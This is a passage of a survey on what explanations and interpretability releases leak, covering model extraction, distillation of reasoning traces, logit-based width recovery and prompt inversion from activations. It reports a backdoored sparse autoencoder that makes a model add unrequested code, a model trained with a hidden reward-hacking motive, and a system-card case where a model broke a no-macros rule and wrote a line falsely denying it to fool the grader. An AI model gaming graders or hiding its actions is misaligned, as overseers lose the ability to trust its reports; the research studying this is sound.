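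Counterfactuals from a private generator gave better results. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) trained a neural network with differential privacy to produce counterfactuals. Their attacker knew nothing about the data and queried the service with random inputs. On a credit dataset, 50 to 200 queries produced a copy with 83–87% fidelity from ordinary counterfactuals and 60–75% from private ones. Over the full range of queries, the private counterfactuals helped the attacker little more than predictions alone did.

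Differential privacy protects the records used to train the generator, but it doesn't guarantee protection against copying the classifier. The researchers suggest that the counterfactuals were less useful for copying because noise in the generator's training kept them from resembling the real data. They trained the classifier without differential privacy, so its predictions could still leak training records.

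*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) protects a narrower secret, the features a malware detector relies on most. It defends against poisoning attacks on detectors trained partly on files that users submit. Attackers add up SHAP scores from many explanations to find the features that make a program look harmless, then use those features to plant a backdoor through the training data. XRAND randomly swaps some of the top features with others ranked a little lower, then adjusts each explanation to match while keeping it as close to the model's behaviour as possible. It makes the swaps once and keeps them, so attackers can't average the changes away.

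When 1% of the training data was poisoned, XRand reduced the attack's success rate against one detector from 77.8% to 10.2%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the altered explanations were about as faithful as the originals. But their faithfulness test covered the top 20% of features, about 470 of them, while XRand mostly rearranges the first 60 or so, so an analyst who reads only the top ten could still be misled. The tests were limited to this kind of poisoning, and XRand can't affect explanations that attackers make from their own model, as in the malware study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

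### When a few queries are enough

Query limits work well against copying attacks that need many queries. If the lender allowed 100 explained decisions a day, the 2.5 million queries in the MEGEX experiment would take about 68 years. But Ezzeddine and colleagues' attacker reached 80% fidelity on the credit data with 50 counterfactuals, which would take less than a day. Without counterfactuals, the same fidelity took more than 1,000 queries. Even a limit of one query would not protect a linear model that returns exact gradients.

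Software such as PRADA looks for suspicious patterns of queries instead of only counting them. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs few queries can look like an ordinary customer, or spread the queries over several accounts. Explanations that reveal more reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, so a service that provides them can rely less on noticing unusual activity.

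A lender worried about attackers who derive explanations from predictions has to limit the predictions too, for instance by returning approvals and refusals instead of exact scores. Attacks that need only the decisions are still possible.

### The explained input

Differentially private training wouldn't have protected the applicant whose income a stranger worked out from a SHAP report, because it protects only the records in the training data, and the applicant's record wasn't among them.

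Oksuz and colleagues call for formal guarantees that cover the explained input, but it isn't clear how strong these could be. If the lender had to send nearly the same letter whether an applicant earned €30,000 or €90,000, it couldn't use the letter to tell anyone that their income was too low. A weaker guarantee might hide only the difference between €30,000 and €31,000, much as rounding the scores does. Allana and Dara tested noise as a defence against attacks that guess private attributes from explanations, and measured both the attack's success and the explanations' faithfulness. This is a sensible way to look for a compromise, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

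The most direct protection is to treat explanation reports as sensitive personal data. The lender can encrypt stored letters, show them only to staff who need them, log who opens them and delete them after a set time. Companies already protect other confidential records this way, but might not think to protect a list of scores without names or incomes. These measures don't stop a customer from posting the letter online, so it also helps to leave out exact scores the customer doesn't need.

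Similar access rules apply to insiders. Few people need to see influence scores that link a decision to particular training records, and customers lose nothing if those scores are withheld from everyone else.

### Files that anyone can download

A lender that publishes a simplified version of its model, such as a decision tree, can't limit how often people query it. Taking it down doesn't remove the copies people have already made, which remain open to attacks that researchers haven't invented yet. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want developers to test these simplified models for leaks before release.

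Differential privacy suits this case better than most defences because its guarantee doesn't depend on which attack someone uses or how often they try. But the guarantee covers the tree only if the lender builds it using nothing but the private model's outputs. If the lender also fits the tree to its customers' records, that step needs its own guarantee.

### What honest users lose

Most of these defences make explanations less useful to the people they are meant for. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured how much a counterfactual raised the probability of the decision the user wanted. Switching from ordinary to private counterfactuals reduced the average increase from 0.243 to 0.121 on the credit data and from 0.700 to 0.445 on card fraud, but raised it slightly on house prices, from 0.633 to 0.678. The private counterfactuals also required smaller changes, but that doesn't help an applicant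 who makes the changes and is refused again.

These measurements came from random inputs. The private counterfactuals were about as unrealistic as those inputs on two of the three datasets, and more unrealistic on the third. The researchers wanted this because a realistic answer to a nonsensical query reveals something about the training data. A real customer needs realistic advice, and the study didn't test whether the private generator would give it.

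A service can also protect its model by offering fewer or less varied counterfactuals, but customers differ in what they can change. An applicant who can't pay off €8,000 of debt may be able to wait until a missed payment is more than a year old. If the lender mentions only the debt, this applicant gets no usable advice. Private training may also move the decision boundary and, as Pawelczyk and colleagues warn, make the suggested changes harder to carry out.

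Rounding, as in the lender's letter about missed payments, harms honest users less. Such defences work best when the attacker needs more precision than the customer does.

### Coverage and gaps

No single defence covers every way of getting hold of an explanation. A lender that answers queries, stores letters and publishes a simplified model would need a different protection for each.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open |
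|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Training records | Applicants' data and the model's secrecy; a large ε gives little formal protection |
| Differentially private explanations (Patel and colleagues) | Reference records used by the explanation software | Applicants' data and the model's secrecy; the budget runs out |
| Clipping, masking, noise and safer settings (Ben Hmida and colleagues) | Membership in the training data | No guarantee; not tested against copying or reconstruction |
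| *TIER* | Membership, against attacks guided by explanations | No guarantee against other attacks |
| MemGuard | Membership, against attacks on confidence scores | Explanations |
| Private counterfactuals (Ezzeddine and colleagues) | The model's secrecy | Copying from predictions alone; advice may not work |
| XRand | A detector's most important features | Attackers who explain their own model; not tested against copying or privacy attacks |
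| Query limits | The model, when copying takes many queries | Attacks with few queries or many accounts; stolen letters; published files |
| Access and retention rules | Applicants' data in stored letters | Letters that customers share |

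## What developers of large language models release about their internals

A single gradient reveals all three weights in the hypothetical lender's model, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no short list of numbers explains why it wrote a particular sentence. Researchers have therefore built tools that work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

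A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a large model each list has thousands of activations, and few of them mean anything on their own. Interpretability tools turn these lists into a form people can read. What an outsider can do with a published tool depends largely on whether the model's weights are also public.

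### Complete tools for an open-weight model

The sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Here σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ when its strength is 1. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalizes using many features at once.

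Suppose activations had only two numbers, and an autoencoder had learned the directions (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for cooking and (0.6, 0.8) for San Francisco. It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from bridges at strength 3 and cooking at strength 4, or from San Francisco alone at strength 5. The sparsity penalty favours the second option. Real autoencoders also have many more features than an activation has numbers, and use only a few of them for each token.

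In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a full set of these tools for Gemma 3, its family of open-weight models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for three places in every layer of five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the autoencoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and some have a million. The set also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer instead of rebuilding its activations, so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the tools have more than a trillion parameters in total.

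One feature in the announcement represents online scams and fraudulent emails. The software shades each word of a text by how active the feature is there, and the shaded words include "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding". The shading shows where the model represents this concept, not which words changed its answer, although it looks like a saliency map.

Anyone can download the Gemma Scope 2 tools under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. People can run them on new text with Gemma 3's public weights or through a demo on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Google DeepMind chose the release's contents and published them once, but people who download the tools can explain any input as often as they like, and no operator can limit or log what they do. For an open-weight model, publishing the tools therefore gives people everything an explanation interface would.

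Released tools can be tampered with. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered autoencoder can make an unchanged language model add unrequested code to its answers.

### Selected features and graphs from closed models

Anthropic has published a good deal about the internals of its Claude models, whose weights are not public. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in commercial use at the time. They trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model.

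The best-known feature that Templeton and colleagues found represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones occur on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features relate to deception, security flaws in code and dangerous or criminal content. The researchers warn against reading too much into these, because a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

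For each featured concept, readers can see the texts that activate it most strongly and a larger random sample. These snippets come from the data used to train the autoencoder, so every feature page publishes a little of that data. Readers can't submit their own text to see which features it activates.

The published features give only a partial view of the model. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues picked the paper's introductory examples because they were easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

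An attribution graph shows how active features led to the answer to one prompt, which a list of those features doesn't. It uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, among other things, that the model plans rhymes ahead. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it began writing that line.

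*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model for a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", active before the tool ran, outweighs a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the sum while reading the question and relied on its own answer.

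An attribution graph is more detailed than a SHAP report because it covers steps inside the model as well as the input. But a published graph covers only how the model processed one prompt, which the developer chose. Making another graph requires the model's weights, and only Anthropic can supply Claude's.

### Activations translated into text

Features and graphs take training to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, wanted an explanation that people could simply read. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor is another that turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

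‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructed activation. If the text left out something important about h, the reconstructor would have trouble recovering it.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 60–80% lower than if they had always returned the average.

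This objective doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. To test whether the two parts had developed a private code, they later paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

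For the rhyme from the Haiku study, the NLA's text for the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentions a rabbit. To test whether this reflected anything in Opus 4.6, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they made this addition strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked.

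NLA explanations also contain many false statements. For example, the explanation for the rabbit rhyme includes a sentence about a white jacket, which does not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks covered only claims about the input. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify because nobody has the right answer to compare them with.

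NLAs sometimes reveal information that is not in the prompt. The researchers tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The Claude model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of such flaws. The NLA's training text contained none of these documents, yet its explanations mentioned flaws in reward models and sometimes named the study. The NLA probably picked up this information from its starting weights, which came from the altered Claude model.

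According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated investigators using an NLA identified the altered model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts without seeing any of its training data. Investigators with other tools did so in less than 3%. The success rate is low for a model deliberately given a hidden motivation, but it shows that an explanation can reveal information about training data to someone who has never seen that data.

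In May 2026 Anthropic released training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models, along with a demo on Neuronpedia. Like Gemma Scope 2, the NLAs work on any input the recipient chooses, but they take much more computation to use because an NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain one activation. Training also takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

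Anthropic said at the time that this cost made NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, by December 2026, tools that translate activations into text were supporting monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but published research on these tools now partly describes a safeguard in use.

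### Findings in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a public document describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Some of Anthropic's cards include findings from interpretability tools, but readers see only the conclusions and excerpts that Anthropic selected.

In one example from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. It gave no reason in its written output. In the NLA explanations, the added line appears as a trick to mislead the grader.

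Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that early versions of Opus 4.6, tested before release, sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The language appeared in the NLA explanations well before the answer began, and in one conversation "Russian" appeared before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Outsiders could have noticed the odd replies but would have had trouble finding the cause.

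Other findings are statistics about many conversations. For example, the NLA explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. The researchers counted a conversation if even one of 50 sampled explanations showed such awareness. They therefore recommend using the percentages to compare tests rather than to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

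### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and some companies show users only a summary of it. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the option of monitoring the trace. If a customer asked such a model to check a loan contract, the summary might be "comparing the two interest rates" when the trace contained several pages of calculations.

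The summary is based on text the model wrote, not on its activations, so it is an explanation but not an interpretability output. Of the explanations of closed models considered here, it is the only one for which ordinary users choose the input. They get a new summary with every question and don't need access to the weights. What outsiders have learned from traces and summaries may differ from what developers intended to show.

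Even a full reasoning trace can omit much of what led to an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are part of Anthropic's case for monitoring activations directly.

### Explanation interfaces for sale

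At least one company has offered an explanation interface for large language models commercially. In December 2024 Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember, a hosted service for two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Customers sent in text and received a list of the features it activated in the model. They could also strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changed. In one demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "business expansion" and "gradual improvement", to classify the tone of financial text with 75% accuracy.

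*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features it found for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger one before release. The removed features included harmful ones, mostly concerning graphic descriptions of crimes, and ones that never activated, so the percentages don't show how many were harmful. Safety researchers could ask for the unfiltered version. Goodfire thought that publishing autoencoders for the open models of the time would not meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough.

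By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated this interface, but the same kind of access is still available elsewhere. Neuronpedia has hosted Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's autoencoder, and its software returns the most active features for any prompt a user enters. Goodfire also published the autoencoder for download under Meta's licence, so anyone with enough computing power can run it privately.

Goodfire's current product, Silico, is meant for companies examining their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites customers to request access, which requires a signed order form under the *Silico Terms of Use*. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A customer who uses Silico this way already has the model, so the explanations don't show an outsider the internals of someone else's model.

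None of these products lets the public explore the activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. For those models, outsiders get fixed releases of selected findings.

| Release | Who can get it | Does the recipient choose the inputs? | Does using it require the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Anyone | Yes | Yes, except in the online demo |
| Features and attribution graphs from Claude | Anyone | No | No |
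| NLAs for open-weight models | Anyone | Yes | Yes, except in the online demo |
| Interpretability findings in system cards | Anyone | No | No |
| Summaries of reasoning traces | Users of the model | Yes | No |
| Ember for Llama models (deprecated by February 2026) | Goodfire's customers | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia | Users of the site | Yes | No |
| Silico | Customers with an order form | Yes | Yes, the customer's own model |

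### What developers hold back

Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet omits the model's size and the units on some plots, and it uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) in place of the real one. Templeton and colleagues explain that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", but they don't say which reason applies to which omission.

Anthropic also kept the autoencoders private. They would be of limited use without Claude's activations to run them on, but they would reveal part of the model's design. The decoder matrix, W_dec, has one row for each number in an activation, so its dimensions alone would give the width of the layer, which helps determine the model's size.

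Anthropic published the method and code for NLAs but not the NLAs trained on Claude. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives a reason. A likely one is that both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model they explain, so publishing Claude's verbalizer would mean publishing a lightly retrained Claude. That would disclose much more than a dictionary of features does.

Smaller details follow the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the layer they used in the Claude models as two-thirds of the way through, while McDougall and colleagues list Gemma's layers by number.

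The difference is smaller for training text. The NLA paper describes its text for Claude as about 95% "pretraining-like", with the rest from conversations with earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind names the two public collections of user prompts behind its chat tools, but says only that the remaining text comes from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. People who download Gemma Scope 2 can therefore inspect every weight of the model and its tools, but cannot look up most of the text used to train them.

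## What probabilities, reasoning traces and activations of language models have leaked

Researchers have published few, if any, attacks that use features, attribution graphs or text descriptions of activations to copy a language model or recover private text. The closest evidence concerns the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, the reasoning traces it writes, and its raw activations. Of these, only activations come from inside the model, as interpretability outputs do, but they are far more detailed than anything developers publish about closed models.

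### Scores that reveal a model's width

To choose its next token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. The last layer computes the scores as

z = W · g

Here g is the list of activations that reaches the last layer, W is that layer's table of weights, and z contains one score per token. The length of g, called h, is the model's hidden width, which is a clue to its total size. The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, the smallest of Meta's first Llama models had a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

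Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If g is (3, 1) for one prompt and (1, 2) for another, the scores are (3, 1, 7, 2) and (1, 2, 4, −1). For a third prompt with g = (4, 3), the scores are (4, 3, 11, 1), which is the sum of the other two lists. Every list this model can produce is a weighted sum of those two. An outsider who never sees an activation can therefore find the width by collecting enough lists and counting those that are not weighted sums of earlier ones.

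The lists also reveal W, though not exactly. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

W · g = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g)

so models with different last layers can give identical scores, and the scores can't show which of these layers is the real one.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this works on commercial models. They first tested it on six open-weight models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions. Then, with OpenAI's permission, they tested it on five models in use in January 2024.

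| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers deleted the weights they had recovered. The services returned much less than the full list of scores, which made the recovery more expensive but didn't prevent it. After hearing of the results, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block such attacks or raise their cost. Such restrictions can also remove options that some customers use to control a model's output.

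The last layer is a small part of a large model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it. They also explained why older copying methods, including Milli and colleagues' gradient-based method, don't work on commercial language models. Those methods make tiny changes to numerical inputs, but language models take whole tokens. Language models also have more complicated components than the networks in those studies and return less precise outputs.

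This attack uses only predictions, so it doesn't show that explanations leak anything. It is relevant to interpretability because Claude's sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic hasn't released, would also reveal the hidden width.

### Why reasoning traces make good training data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission. Reasoning traces are especially valuable for this. If a teacher compares two loans and answers that one is €340 cheaper, the trace gives the student every step of the calculation to train on, which the answer alone leaves out.

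The order of the steps matters too. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often can't reach a difficult conclusion without writing down intermediate results. A trace breaks the problem into steps small enough for the student to learn.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, also looked at which tokens a student learns most from. At each position, training compares the probabilities the student predicted with the token that actually came next, and corrects the student's scores. The squared size of the correction is

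Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

where pᵢ is the probability the student gave to token i, and p_y is the probability it gave to the actual token. With only two possible tokens, this is 0.02 if the student gave the actual token a probability of 90%, and 1.62 if it gave it 10%. Surprising tokens therefore have much more influence on training than expected ones.

In the traces that Ding and colleagues examined, many of the surprising tokens came from remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which give a human reader almost no information about the problem. They may matter because "Wait" often comes just before the teacher checks or abandons a step, so the student may be learning when to do the same.

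### Campaigns to collect Claude's outputs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counts over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's breakdown indicates that not all of these exchanges captured reasoning traces.

MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and Anthropic says they targeted coding and software tool use. Moonshot AI generated over 3.4 million, for similar purposes and for data analysis and computer vision. It tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase. DeepSeek generated just over 150,000, including requests for Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning and to grade answers. Reasoning that Claude writes on request is ordinary output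 and may differ from the hidden trace.

Only about a fifth of the exchanges came from campaigns that reportedly showed any interest in reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those exchanges were attempts to extract reasoning, or how many succeeded. Anthropic hasn't published the account records behind its attributions, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since the first report. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total, and says this campaign targeted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train its Qwen models. The figure counts exchanges, so it doesn't show how many genuine traces Alibaba obtained.

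### Students that never saw a trace

Companies hide reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested how well this works when the user still gets the answer and a summary. They trained a model on the traces of an openly available reasoning model to write a plausible trace for a given question, answer and summary. They then used it to write traces for the outputs of a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and trained student models on the results.

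An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the invented traces got 52.4% of the problems right on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions. It got 16.4% when trained on only GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the invented traces got 31.6% on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, compared with 19.7% when trained on the traces of the weak open model that had taught the trace writer.

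The JEEBench comparison is more informative than the MATH500 one. Both sets of JEEBench training data contained full traces, so the difference of 12 percentage points gives a rough idea of what the closed model's outputs contributed. The MATH500 gap is harder to interpret because training on answers alone can make a student worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model that way, its MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. Some of the 36-point gap for Llama may therefore exist because this training made the comparison student worse.

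The researchers repeated the exercise with DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, to see whether the invented traces resembled real ones. When the training traces came from a much weaker model, the invented traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the originals. They scored 52.8 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens when the trace writer had a summary, and 49.0 when it had only the question and answer.

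This 3.8-point gain is small, and it comes close to measuring what the summary leaks beyond the answer. Zhang and colleagues think it understates the summaries' benefit, since summaries also made the individual steps more coherent and correct. But the small gain suggests that the answer, which no provider can withhold, already contained much of what the trace writer needed.

The students acquired some of the closed model's ability, but not its actual words. A trace can also contain passwords or private information from a user's files, which a plausible invented trace would not recover.

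### Defences that fade with further training

Ding and colleagues tried to make traces less useful for training without hiding them from users. A small model rewrites each trace, removing remarks such as "Hmm" and putting each conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can easily follow an argument in that order, but a student model trained on the rewritten traces learns to state conclusions before working them out.

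In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, and respondents clearly preferred them to summaries. Student models learned less from the rewritten traces. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.88% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on them, compared with 54.17% after training on the originals. The defence therefore lowered the student's score by about two of the competition's 30 questions. A competitor would probably still find the rewritten traces well worth having.

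Antidistillation sampling, an older defence, makes the teacher model favour tokens that should make its reasoning trace less useful for training a student model. It can also make the trace harder to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language after an English question, and others that became incoherent even though the final answer was right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found similar shortcomings and proposes a less noticeable alternative that interferes only with selected reasoning steps.

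Researchers usually test such defences by measuring the student immediately after distillation. A company building a competitive model would probably then train the student with reinforcement learning, which has it attempt many problems and reinforces the successful attempts. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with this extra stage.

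One study applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a small teacher model, reducing the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three strengths made the student worse after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept in a product.

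Distillation seems to increase the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning seems to make those successes more frequent. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, but they can be rare. For example, a student that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A defence can therefore make a student much less accurate and still leave it with the occasional successes it needs.

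Javaheri and colleagues found the same thing with summaries. They had a weak model expand summaries of an open model's reasoning into full-length traces. A student model trained on these traces did worse at first than one trained on the real traces, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The pattern was the same with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no real traces from it for comparison.

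Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues had already recovered hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Google had fixed the flaw by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their tests.

These students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that competitors train. The study didn't test the rewriting defence of Ding and colleagues. A student trained on rewritten traces might recover in the same way, since rewriting removes very little information, but this is a guess. Javaheri and colleagues think providers would do better to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is difficult when attackers spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

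Like published interpretability findings, summaries are explanations that are much shorter than what they describe. The two differ in who chooses the questions and how many answers there are. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions to collect outputs from the closed model, and the campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges. A system card with a few dozen excerpts couldn't supply that much training data.

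### Recovering a prompt from activations

Companies sometimes store or transmit activations in place of text. For instance, a phone might run the first few layers of a model and send the resulting activations to a server, so that the user's words never leave the phone. This protects the user only if nobody can turn the activations back into words.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The theorem is about the activations at the last token of the prompt in the final layer, the ones from which the model predicts what comes next. If r(s; θ) stands for these activations, given prompt s and weights θ, then for any two prompts s and s′

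s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability 1. The proof takes two different prompts and asks for which weights they would collide, meaning that their activations would be identical.

- The squared distance between the two sets of activations is a very smooth function of the weights (mathematicians call it real-analytic). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.
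- It isn't zero everywhere, because the researchers can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Collisions are therefore confined to a set with no volume.
- Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing exactly in that set.
- A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

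With a single weight θ, the squared distance might be (2θ − 6)². The prompts would collide only if θ were exactly 3, which has probability zero when θ is drawn at random from a continuous range.

The theorem covers the standard design of language models if their components are smooth enough. It doesn't cover quantised models, whose developers have rounded the weights to save memory. It also doesn't establish how far apart the activations are, and a computer with limited precision could fail to distinguish two that are extremely close. The researchers therefore checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no collisions. They found none in quantised models either.

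Knowing that only one prompt fits doesn't make it easy to find. The method that Nikolaou and colleagues developed recovers the prompt exactly, but it needs

- the model's weights,
- the activations for every token of the prompt at one known layer, and
- values accurate enough to distinguish the right token from the others.

The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so someone searching for the prompt that produced them can work through it one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but this search tests at most 50,000 candidates at each position, or a million altogether.

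On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the method recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 10-token prompts from quantised versions of two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The theorem implies that the last token's activations alone determine the whole prompt, but the researchers left efficient recovery from those activations alone to future work.

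Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied the errors in imperfectly recovered text. Their method also needs the weights and the activations for every token. On 10-token snippets of web text, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every one of the same prompts at least 27 times as fast, so the newer study is more useful for its error analysis than for its recovery method.

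Most of the errors were in common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's token representations. The method recovered content words almost perfectly. A failed attempt on a sentence about someone's illness would therefore probably get the illness right and a preposition wrong. The method could also detect its own errors without the original text, because the activations stopped matching from the first wrong word onward.

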